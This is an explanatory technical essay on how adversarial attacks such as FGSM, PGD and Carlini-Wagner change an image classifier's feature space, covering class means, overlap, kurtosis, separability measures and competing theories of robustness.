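# How Adversarial Perturbations Change a Network's Feature Space: Class Means, Overlap, Tails and Robustness

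## Adversarial inputs, features and the quantities measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a neural network err. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers. Altering the pixel values of a correctly labelled photograph, too slightly for a person to see, can make a network assign a wrong label, often with high confidence. In a well-known example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph of a panda by moving each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

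A network computes many layers of intermediate values before it outputs a label, and a perturbation that changes the label must first change those values. Tracking these changes is one way to study why networks fail. It also bears on whether a network that keeps its classes far apart internally might be harder to fool with small perturbations. The answer depends heavily on which groups of points one measures and which measure one uses.

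### From pixels to label

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. In *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, Steinberg and Munro (2021) trained a fairly typical network with 18 layers and about 11 million parameters on these images. It labelled 92.76% of the test images correctly.

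All the layers before the last one serve to turn the 3,072 pixel values into 512 other numbers. These 512 activations of the penultimate layer are the features, written $h(x)$ for an input $x$, and the space in which they lie is the feature space or latent space. The last layer is linear. It holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each class and computes one raw score per class, the logit:

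$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

The softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It preserves their order, so the predicted label is the class with the largest logit.

A perturbation $\delta$ changes only the pixels, so the network applies the same trained weights to $x+\delta$. The features shift by $\Delta h = h(x+\delta) - h(x)$, and the gap between the logit of the correct class $y$ and that of a rival $k$ changes by $(w_y - w_k)\cdot \Delta h$. The gap to the highest rival is the margin, and the label flips when it falls below zero. Only the part of $\Delta h$ along $w_y - w_k$ affects the gap between those two classes. The size of a feature shift is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the label, since a large shift in other directions can leave the label unchanged, while a small shift can flip it if the features started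 close to a boundary.

### Budgets and attacks

The budget, $\epsilon$, sets how small $\delta$ must be under some norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the $L_0$ norm counts how many pixels differ. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for all three and acknowledged that none of them matches human perception perfectly. On CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 in $L_\infty$, meaning that every colour value may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, and 0.5 in $L_2$. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces an $L_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual $L_2$ budget.

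Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear argument to explain why such small changes matter. Take a single unit that computes $w \cdot x$ over $n$ inputs. The perturbation $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ moves every input in the direction that raises the output, and the total rise is $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, or $\epsilon m n$ if the weights have average magnitude $m$. The per-pixel change stays at $\epsilon$ while the effect grows with $n$. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel, so the typical total grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. For 3,072 inputs with weights of equal magnitude, the perturbation $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ has about 55 times the typical effect of random noise.

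Real networks are not linear, but their gradients are easy to compute, and most attacks follow them. Let $J(x,y)$ be the training loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, takes one step of full size:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts at $x_0 = x$ and repeats

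$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\}$$

where the clipping pulls each pixel value back to within $\epsilon$ of the original and into the valid range. Recomputing the gradient at each step lets the attack follow the curve of the loss, which FGSM cannot do.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version made standard by *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), uses the same update but starts at a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can restart it many times. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library for such attacks, therefore treats BIM as PGD under the $L_\infty$ norm without the random start. Usage is looser in practice. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues,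 2023) uses the name PGD for a ten-step attack that starts from the clean image. It also uses a targeted version, which replaces the correct label with a chosen wrong label $y_t$ and updates the image to reduce $J(x,y_t)$. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) turns the problem around. Where PGD fixes the budget and maximises the loss, CW looks for the smallest change that succeeds:

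$$\min_\delta \; \lVert\delta\rVert_p + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the function $f$ measures how far the target class $t$ scores below the highest-scoring other class, a binary search finds the smallest constant $c$ for which the attack succeeds, and $\kappa$ sets the margin by which the target class must score above the others. With $\kappa = 0$, the usual choice, the objective doesn't reward going further once the label changes, whereas PGD keeps increasing the loss until its steps run out. The two attacks are therefore likely to move features to different places even when both succeed on every image, and a finding about "adversarial features" from one may not hold for the other.

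Steinberg and Munro ran untargeted FGSM, BIM and CW on the 9,276 test images that their network had labelled correctly. The network still labelled 17.2% of these correctly after FGSM at 3/255, 0.5% after ten steps of BIM with the same limit, and none after CW. The CW changes were so small that rounding the pixels to whole steps of 1/255 mostly undid them.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

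Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Clean accuracy is the same share with no attack. Both are usually computed over the whole test set. The 17.2% above excludes images the network misclassified before the attack, so it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 16%.

Robust accuracy depends on both the attack and the perturbation budget. For PGD-trained networks of one common design, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. At any given budget, a measured figure is only an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it, and figures from a single attack have often been too high. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of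 Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested 49 defended networks and found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts the network as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on a ratio of logit differences. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients.

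The variety of attacks guards against a failure of PGD. If a network's logits are very large, $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD can't use it to find an adversarial input. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network where the gradient was zero at almost every pixel. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.22% under the full ensemble. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, was enough to make PGD work again. A training method that drives classes far apart can easily inflate logits, so its robustness may be overstated if it is measured with PGD alone.

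AutoAttack remains the usual test of robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results under FGSM, PGD, CW and AutoAttack, and treats AutoAttack as the most reliable. However, AutoAttack can overestimate a particular network's robustness. On RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, the second-placed CIFAR-10 entry in April 2026 scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design.

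The defence that has best survived this scrutiny is adversarial training, which means training a network on perturbed inputs made against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, giving equal weight to clean and perturbed images of handwritten digits, and the error rate on FGSM inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size instead left it at 86.2%. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in its general form:

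$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is an attack, which they approximate with PGD on each batch of images, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting images. In a later evaluation with AutoAttack, their CIFAR-10 network had 44.04% robust accuracy and 87.14% clean accuracy. TRADES, a popular variant, combines the ordinary loss on clean images with a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed versions of the same image.

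Robust accuracy has improved since then but is still well below clean accuracy. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. The top entry for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, had 75.22% and 42.66%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 98 robust CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024 and found mean accuracies of 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

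### Means, spread, tails and overlap

Let $h_{i,c}$ be the features of the $i$-th of $n$ inputs in class $c$. The class mean, or centre of mass, is their average, and the within-class covariance describes how the points scatter around their own means:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_{i,c}, \qquad \Sigma_W = \mathrm{avg}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top$$

The between-class covariance describes how the class means spread around the global mean $\mu_G$: $\Sigma_B = \mathrm{avg}_c\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$. The trace of either matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total variance of that kind.

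Covariance is blind to the shape of a distribution. For that, researchers often take one quantity at a time, such as a single feature or logit $u$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and compute the excess kurtosis:

$$\kappa_{\mathrm{ex}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(u-m)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

(This is unrelated to the $\kappa$ of the CW attack.) A Gaussian has a score of zero, and a heavy-tailed distribution, one with more extreme values than a Gaussian of the same variance, has a score above zero. Doubling every deviation from the mean leaves the score unchanged, so claims of wider spread and heavier tails need separate evidence.

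Kurtosis is also easy to misread when a sample mixes two groups. Suppose an attack moves some inputs to a distant cluster and fails on the rest, and that both clusters are tight, with no heavy tails of their own. The excess kurtosis of the whole sample is about −2 if the attack moves half of the inputs, and about +15 if it moves one in twenty.

Class overlap is the error of the best possible rule for telling two classes apart from their features. For two equally common classes with feature densities $p_a$ and $p_b$,

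$$\text{overlap} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \min\left(p_a(h),\, p_b(h)\right)\,dh$$

which runs from 0 for classes that never coincide to ½ for classes with identical distributions. If both are Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the overlap equals $\Phi(-D/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $D^2 = (\mu_a-\mu_b)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_a-\mu_b)$. At $D=2$ the overlap is about 16%, and at $D=4$ about 2%. The distance between the means counts only relative to the spread, so a paper that reports how far the means moved and omits the covariance has told us nothing yet about overlap. Nobody knows the true densities in 512 dimensions, of course. In practice researchers use the error of some trained rule on fresh data, which, sampling noise aside, can only overstate the overlap.

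### Four measures of separability

Separability is how well one can tell named groups of points apart in feature space. Researchers measure it in at least four ways, which can give conflicting results.

Linear-probe accuracy is the accuracy, on held-out points, of a new linear classifier fitted to a frozen network's features. Its meaning depends on which features the probe was fitted to. A probe fitted to clean features and scored on perturbed ones tests whether the old boundaries still work, while a probe fitted to perturbed features tests whether those features still contain class information that a linear classifier can use.

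Nearest-class-mean accuracy is the fraction of points classified correctly when each point $h$ is assigned to the class with the closest mean, $\arg\min_c \lVert h-\mu_c\rVert$. Su and colleagues use means from the clean training data even when they score perturbed inputs. The measure has no adjustable boundary, and it does badly when a class forms several clusters or when classes have very unequal spreads.

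Steinberg and Munro measure nearest-neighbour agreement by finding the clean point closest to each perturbed one and checking whether its class matches the label the network gives the perturbed input. The score is the fraction of matches. Because it depends only on the immediate neighbourhood, it works for irregularly shaped clusters. A high score means that perturbed inputs land among clean members of the class the network mistakes them for.

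The last measure is the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)$ in its simplest form. Su and colleagues report a related quantity, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B^\dagger\Sigma_W)$, where † marks a pseudo-inverse. Its numerator holds the within-class term, so a small value means good separation. A value near zero is one sign of neural collapse, a late stage of training in which each class's features gather at its mean. Ten class means span at most nine of the 512 feature dimensions, and the pseudo-inverse discards any within-class spread in the other 503, which the simple ratio includes.

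Steinberg and Munro reduce the 512 features to two before computing their agreement score, because they want to judge visualisations. Principal component analysis, the oldest method for doing this, finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues. Keeping the first two preserves as much variance as any two-dimensional linear projection can, but the classes may not differ along those directions. Newer methods such as t-SNE and UMAP map the points nonlinearly to keep close neighbours close.

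### Which groups are apart?

A claim that "the classes are well separated" can refer to any of four comparisons, and papers do not always specify which.

One can compare features in four ways. The first is to compare clean classes with each other, which describes the network before any attack. The second is to group perturbed inputs by true label, so that a perturbed cat counts as a cat wherever its features moved. The third is to group the same inputs by predicted label, so that a cat the network classifies as a dog counts as a dog. The fourth is to ignore labels and compare clean inputs with perturbed ones, which is the comparison that matters for building an attack detector.

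The four quantities are only loosely related, as a made-up example shows. A network classifies cats and dogs using two features. Clean cats cluster around (−5, 0) and clean dogs around (5, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, and the network classifies an input as a dog whenever the first feature is positive. The table gives the approximate accuracy of the best linear probe, refitted for each pair of groups, under three attacks.

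| Effect of the attack on features | Robust accuracy | Clean cats and dogs | Perturbed, by true label | Perturbed, by predicted label | Clean and perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cats and dogs trade places | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| A random half of them trade places | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| The second feature rises by 10 for all | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

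The clean classes score 100% throughout, while robust accuracy ranges from 0% to 100%, because the comparison does not measure how far the features move when the pixels change slightly. Steinberg and Munro's network is a real example. A linear layer on its features classifies 92.76% of clean test images correctly, but BIM at 3/255 removes almost all of that accuracy.

Grouping by true label gives 100% for both the harmless attack and the most destructive one. The destructive attack moves every cat among the dogs and every dog among the cats, so the groups swap places but remain as distinct as before. A nearest-class-mean rule that keeps the clean means would score 0% for this attack, so the two measures lead to opposite conclusions. Only the attack that fails on half the images mixes the true-label groups.

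Perturbed inputs grouped by predicted label are always linearly separable in the penultimate features, because the last layer is itself a linear classifier and its boundaries define the groups. The result in the predicted-label column was therefore to be expected. Where the inputs land within the predicted class's region can be informative, for instance how close they are to that class's clean mean. Group sizes also need checking, because an untargeted attack may send most inputs to a few classes. Su and colleagues avoid this with a targeted attack that sends each class to the next one in a fixed cycle.

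In the last column, a detector could catch only the attack that does no harm. In the first row, perturbed cats are perfectly distinguishable from clean cats, and the difference disappears only when the two classes are pooled, because the perturbed dogs occupy the region where the clean cats were.

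## Theory: how a perturbation moves class means, spreads and tails

In a two-class model with a single linear score, a perturbation of fixed size moves the class means but leaves their spreads and tails unchanged. Spreads widen and tails grow heavier only if the network is more sensitive at some inputs than at others. The three worked examples below use invented numbers to show that means, spreads, tails and overlap can change almost independently.

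### Moving the means

Suppose a classifier predicts one of two equally common classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, from the sign of a linear score $u = w\cdot x + b$. On clean inputs, the score is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, and its mean is +2 for $y=+1$ and −2 for $y=-1$.

The cross-entropy loss falls as $yu$ rises, so its gradient with respect to the input points along $-yw$, and FGSM gives $x' = x - \epsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The score becomes

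$$u' = u - y\,\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Every input in a class therefore moves by the same amount, $s = \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, towards the other class, so the spread and kurtosis of each class do not change. With 3,072 pixel values and a budget of 8/255, weights with an average absolute value of 0.04 produce a shift of about 4.

After the attack the accuracy is $\Phi(2-s)$, and the overlap between the two perturbed classes is $\Phi(-|2-s|)$.

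| Shift $s$ | Class means after the attack | Accuracy | Overlap, by true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 and −2 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | +1 and −1 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | −2 and +2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Accuracy falls all the way down the table, while the overlap rises and then returns to its clean value. At a shift of 4 the classes have swapped places, like the cats and dogs in the earlier example, and the same classifier with its sign reversed would classify 97.7% of inputs correctly.

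The attacker used the true label to choose the direction of each shift. This alone can separate the classes, so separation after the attack does not show that the class information survived. Suppose the score was useless before the attack, with a mean of 0 in both classes. A shift of 2 would move one class mean to −2 and the other to +2, and a probe fitted to the perturbed scores would reach 97.7% accuracy. If the attacker instead used the classifier's predicted label, both classes would undergo the same transformation and the overlap would stay at 50%. Anyone who fits a probe to perturbed features needs a control of this kind.

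*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses the same construction in several dimensions. The attack replaces each Gaussian feature vector $v$ with $v - \epsilon y\Delta^*$, where $\Delta^*$ is a fixed direction set by the classifier's weights. This shifts the class means without changing the covariance.

### Widening the spread

Suppose two classes have means at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) in a two-feature space, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 on both axes. An attack then raises the standard deviation on the second axis to 10 in both classes.

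The best rule for telling the classes apart does not use the second axis, so its error is $\Phi(-3)$, or 0.13%, before and after. The error would stay at 0.13% even if the distribution on the second axis had very heavy tails, as long as it was the same for both classes and independent of the first axis. The direction of the spread matters, because a standard deviation of 3 on the first axis would raise the error to 16%.

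Some measures of separability are misleading here. The total within-class variance grows from 2 to 101, so the ratio $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)$ falls from 4.5 to 0.09, as it would if the classes had merged. The version with the pseudo-inverse, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B^\dagger\Sigma_W)$, does not depend on the second axis and stays at 1/9.

### Fattening the tails

An attack can also widen the spread unevenly across inputs. Suppose that the perturbed values of one feature have variance 1 for 90% of inputs and variance 9 for the 10% at which the network is most sensitive, and that both groups are Gaussian with the same mean. The variance of the whole sample is $0.9\times1 + 0.1\times9 = 1.8$ and its fourth central moment is $3(0.9\times1^2 + 0.1\times9^2) = 27$, so the kurtosis is $27/1.8^2 \approx 8.3$, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. About 0.7% of values lie more than four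 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.006% for a Gaussian.

The general formula for such a mixture is short. If $V$ is the variance that applies to a randomly chosen input, then

$$\text{kurtosis} = 3\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathbb{E}[V]^2}\right)$$

An attack raises the kurtosis here only if it spreads some inputs more than others. A heavy-tailed sample may therefore be a mixture of groups that are not heavy-tailed themselves. One can check this by grouping the inputs by sensitivity, for example by gradient size, and computing the kurtosis within each group. If unequal sensitivity fully explains the heavy tails, the kurtosis within each group should drop back to about 3.

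Heavier tails can increase or reduce overlap, depending on how far apart the classes are. When two classes with this mixed distribution have means of +3 and −3, their overlap is 1.7%, compared with 1.3% for Gaussians of the same variance. With means of +1 and −1, the overlap is 18.0% for the mixture and 22.8% for the Gaussians. At a fixed variance, a distribution with more extreme values also has more values close to its mean, which reduces overlap when the classes are near each other.

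Probability theory defines a heavy tail more strictly. $P(U>t)$ must fall more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{\lambda t}P(U>t)$ grows without limit for every $\lambda>0$. No feature or logit $u$ of an image classifier built from the usual continuous layers can meet this definition. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the set of possible images is closed and bounded, and a continuous function on such a set is bounded. Therefore $|u|$ never exceeds some $B$, and the tail probability beyond $B$ is zero. An attack cannot push $u$ past $B$ either, because the perturbed image must also stay within the valid pixel range.

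The claim that attacks produce heavy tails is thus about finite samples, as is any claim based on a measured tail. It can still be true and useful, but kurtosis is unreliable evidence for it. A single outlier in a sample of $N$ values can raise the kurtosis to about $N-2$, so one odd image among a thousand could raise it to about 998. A single outlier has less effect on tail quantiles.

### From feature distance to pixel distance

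Robustness depends on how far the pixels must move before the label changes. The local Lipschitz constant relates this distance to the margin. It is the most that an output can change per unit of input change near a given input.

Write $g_k(x) = z_y(x) - z_k(x)$ for the logit gap to a rival class $k$, so that the margin $m(x)$ is the smallest of these gaps. Suppose that within a distance $R$ of $x$, none of the gaps changes by more than $L$ per unit of input change. Then for any perturbation $\delta$ shorter than $R$,

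$$g_k(x+\delta) \;\ge\; g_k(x) - L\lVert\delta\rVert \;\ge\; m(x) - L\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $\lVert\delta\rVert < m(x)/L$. No shorter perturbation can change the label, so the robust radius $r(x)$, the distance to the nearest input with a different label, satisfies

$$r(x) \;\ge\; \min\left(R,\; \frac{m(x)}{L}\right)$$

For the linear score above, the bound is exact. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the score can change by at most $\lVert w\rVert_1$ per unit of $\epsilon$, so an input's predicted class can flip once $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ reaches $|u|$. For a deep network, the bound is usually loose because $L$ has to cover the steepest point in the ball. The gradient at $x$ is not enough to set $L$, since the network may be steeper nearby.

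Rewriting the bound in terms of features shows what separability contributes. The distance from $h(x)$ to the boundary with class $k$ in feature space is $d_k = g_k(x)/\lVert w_y - w_k\rVert_2$. If the features move by at most $L_h$ per unit of input change, then

$$r(x) \;\ge\; \min\left(R,\; \min_k \frac{d_k}{L_h}\right)$$

Training that pushes the classes apart raises $d_k$, but it may raise $L_h$ just as much. The distribution of clean features does not show whether it has, because $L_h$ depends on how the network maps images outside the dataset.

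The simplest case is a change of scale. Suppose we multiply every feature and the last layer's biases by ten. The class means and the logits are then ten times as far apart, and the Lipschitz constant is ten times as large. Every input keeps its predicted label, so the true robust accuracy is unchanged at every perturbation budget.

Measures that ignore scale, such as the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter, have the same problem. Suppose a one-dimensional score $u$ has classes centred at +3 and −3 with unit spread, and is replaced by $\tanh(cu)$. As $c$ grows, the network becomes steeper at the boundary and almost all of each class gathers near +1 or −1, much as in neural collapse. The ratio rises from 9 towards about 184. But $\tanh(cu)$ always has the same sign as $u$, so no input changes its label and robustness is unchanged.

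A theory therefore has to explain why the boundaries of real networks lie so close to ordinary images in pixel distance. There are several competing explanations.

### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to small changes to many input values adding up. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found this unconvincing. If the weights and pixel values keep the same typical size, the change $w\cdot\delta$ and the score $w\cdot x$ both grow with the number of pixels, and their ratio stays constant.

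They checked this on MNIST images of handwritten 3s and 7s, using a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. At 28 by 28 pixels, fooling it on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of 4.6. At 200 by 200 pixels it took 31, roughly the length that the same change per pixel would have in the larger image. The perturbations looked equally strong at both sizes, and people could easily see them.

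They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier puts all its weight on the right half, so an attacker can cross the boundary only by turning that half grey. A person would then also place the image between the classes.

Tanay and Griffin propose instead that adversarial examples arise from the angle of the boundary. They compare a linear classifier with the nearest-class-mean rule, whose boundary crosses the line between the two class means at its midpoint and at right angles. They show that when the classifier's boundary passes close to the same midpoint, the strength of its adversarial examples equals the angle between its weight vector and that of the nearest-class-mean rule. At an angle of zero, the shortest path across the boundary leads straight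 towards the other class. Near 90 degrees, the boundary passes so close to the data that a small step in an irrelevant direction can cross it.

A classifier can tilt like this and lose almost no accuracy. Suppose the data have variance 1 along the main direction and variance $10^{-6}$ along another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes the predicted labels of only 0.2% of the data. If the class means lie on the main axis, their distance from the boundary falls by a factor of about six. The class means and the spread of the score shrink together, so the overlap between the classes barely changes.

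I think this is the clearest case of separation without robustness, because the two classifiers separate the same data equally well but differ sixfold in the perturbation they can tolerate.

Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial vulnerability to weak regularisation (too small a penalty on large weights), which lets a classifier's boundary tilt to classify a few more training points correctly. Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so for now their explanation extends to deep networks only by analogy.

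Random noise can also fail to reveal a nearby decision boundary. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. For the median pair, test accuracy was 95.8%, and a gradient-based attack succeeded on 90.0% of test images. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image. With noise up to twice the length of the smallest attack they had found, only 0.17% of these images changed label under at least one of the 2,000 draws. The share rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 40.6% at ten times.

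Their explanation assumes a flat boundary close to an image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and in $n$ dimensions this is typically $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the noise's length. The chance of crossing therefore falls exponentially with $n$. The theory fits the results much better at small noise levels than at large ones. With 3,072 dimensions, noise ten times as long as the attack and 2,000 draws per image, a flat boundary would give about 3 successes per 100,000 images, far below the observed 40.6%. Either real boundaries curve towards the image, or the attack often missed the shortest route. If the true distance were half of what the attack found, noise would cross a flat boundary for nearly every image.

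### Interference between superposed directions

Another account attributes adversarial vulnerability to the way networks store information. A network may represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions for these properties cannot all be at right angles, so a change in one property also registers partly as a change in others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* that attacks exploit this interference.

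Their main experiment uses an artificial task. The input consists of $k$ groups of numbers, one group per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. A linear encoder $W_e$ compresses the input to $m<k$ dimensions, and a decoder computes one logit per class. They can exclude any perturbation that changes the correct class, because the sums determine that class.

Let $v_i$ be the direction in which input $i$ moves the compressed representation, and let $v_a$ and $v_b$ be the directions of two classes. If the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, as it was in their trained networks, the logit gap changes by $(v_b - v_a)^\top W_e\delta$. For a fixed $L_2$ length this is largest when

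$$\delta \propto W_e^\top(v_b - v_a), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad |\delta_i| \propto |v_i^\top(v_b - v_a)|$$

The best attack thus changes every input whose direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes, including those that belong to neither class. PGD perturbations matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

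This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula is the gradient of a linear function and PGD follows gradients, so the two should agree with or without superposition. A network given as many dimensions as classes provided stronger evidence. It learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any budget tested, because any perturbation that changed the prediction also changed the correct answer. With $m$ held fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes rose.

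The same geometry may explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Rotating all the directions together leaves the best attack unchanged, so networks with the same arrangement of directions should be vulnerable to the same attacks. With 7 classes in 2 dimensions and strongly correlated inputs, differently initialised networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 94% of attacks transferred. With uncorrelated inputs, 18% transferred.

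To test a more realistic network, Stevinson and colleagues froze a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and inserted a narrow layer before the output. Narrowing this layer from 10 dimensions to 2 cut clean accuracy from 81% to 54%, and robust accuracy fell by a larger proportion. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have hundreds of features for ten classes, so there is ample room for the class directions. If superposition makes these networks vulnerable, it must be among properties other than the classes, which this experiment doesn't test.

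Stevinson and colleagues also found a network that is vulnerable without superposition. It was trained to add two numbers modulo $P$, and it represents them as sines and cosines along directions at right angles. It answers every clean input correctly, but small perturbations that distort these waves fool it. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. This is rather discouraging for separability, since even directions at right angles did not protect the network.

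### Separable by which property?

In the Gaussian model of Wang and colleagues, a class may be separable by the wrong property. For example, most training photographs of water birds have water in the background, so a classifier can learn the background (a spurious property) instead of the bird (the core property).

They measure the separability of each property by $m_i = \mu_i^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}\mu_i$, where the two values of the property have means $\pm\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$, so $m_i$ is a quarter of the $D^2$ used earlier for overlap. They train a linear classifier on clean data, perturb the data to attack it, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then test both classifiers on clean data in which the spurious correlation no longer holds.

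When the spurious property was more separable than the core property and the correlation was strong, training on perturbed data made the second classifier worse under both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks. $L_\infty$ perturbations could improve it if the correlation was moderate or if the core property was more separable.

The shifts of the means partly explain this. With unit covariance, an $L_\infty$ attack subtracts the same amount from every coordinate, so the less separable property loses a larger fraction of its signal. An $L_2$ attack shifts each coordinate in proportion to its weight. The clean classifier gives the core property more weight relative to its mean, so the core property loses the larger fraction.

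Wang and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data with linear classifiers, and they measured robustness to a change in the mix of groups. We can therefore infer little from their results about robust accuracy under attack. The results do show that the effect of training on perturbed inputs depends on which property separates the classes, and that a single figure for class separability can hide which property that is.

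### Class regions that fill the input space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the whole set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, meaning all images with $p(c\mid x) > 0.9$. To sample this region, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence passes the threshold. They then estimate the region's dimension, mainly with the participation ratio

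$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and $D$ if it is spread evenly over $D$ directions.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy, the region of inputs the network assigns to a class had a participation ratio (the effective number of directions it spreads over) of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The ratio for real photographs in a class was about 10. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region spread over nearly every direction must pass close to every image, including images of other classes.

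They make the argument precise for a region shaped like a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the pixel cube. The expected squared distance from a random image to its surface is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\mathrm{eff}}\right)^2$$

where $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each direction that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In their simulations the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

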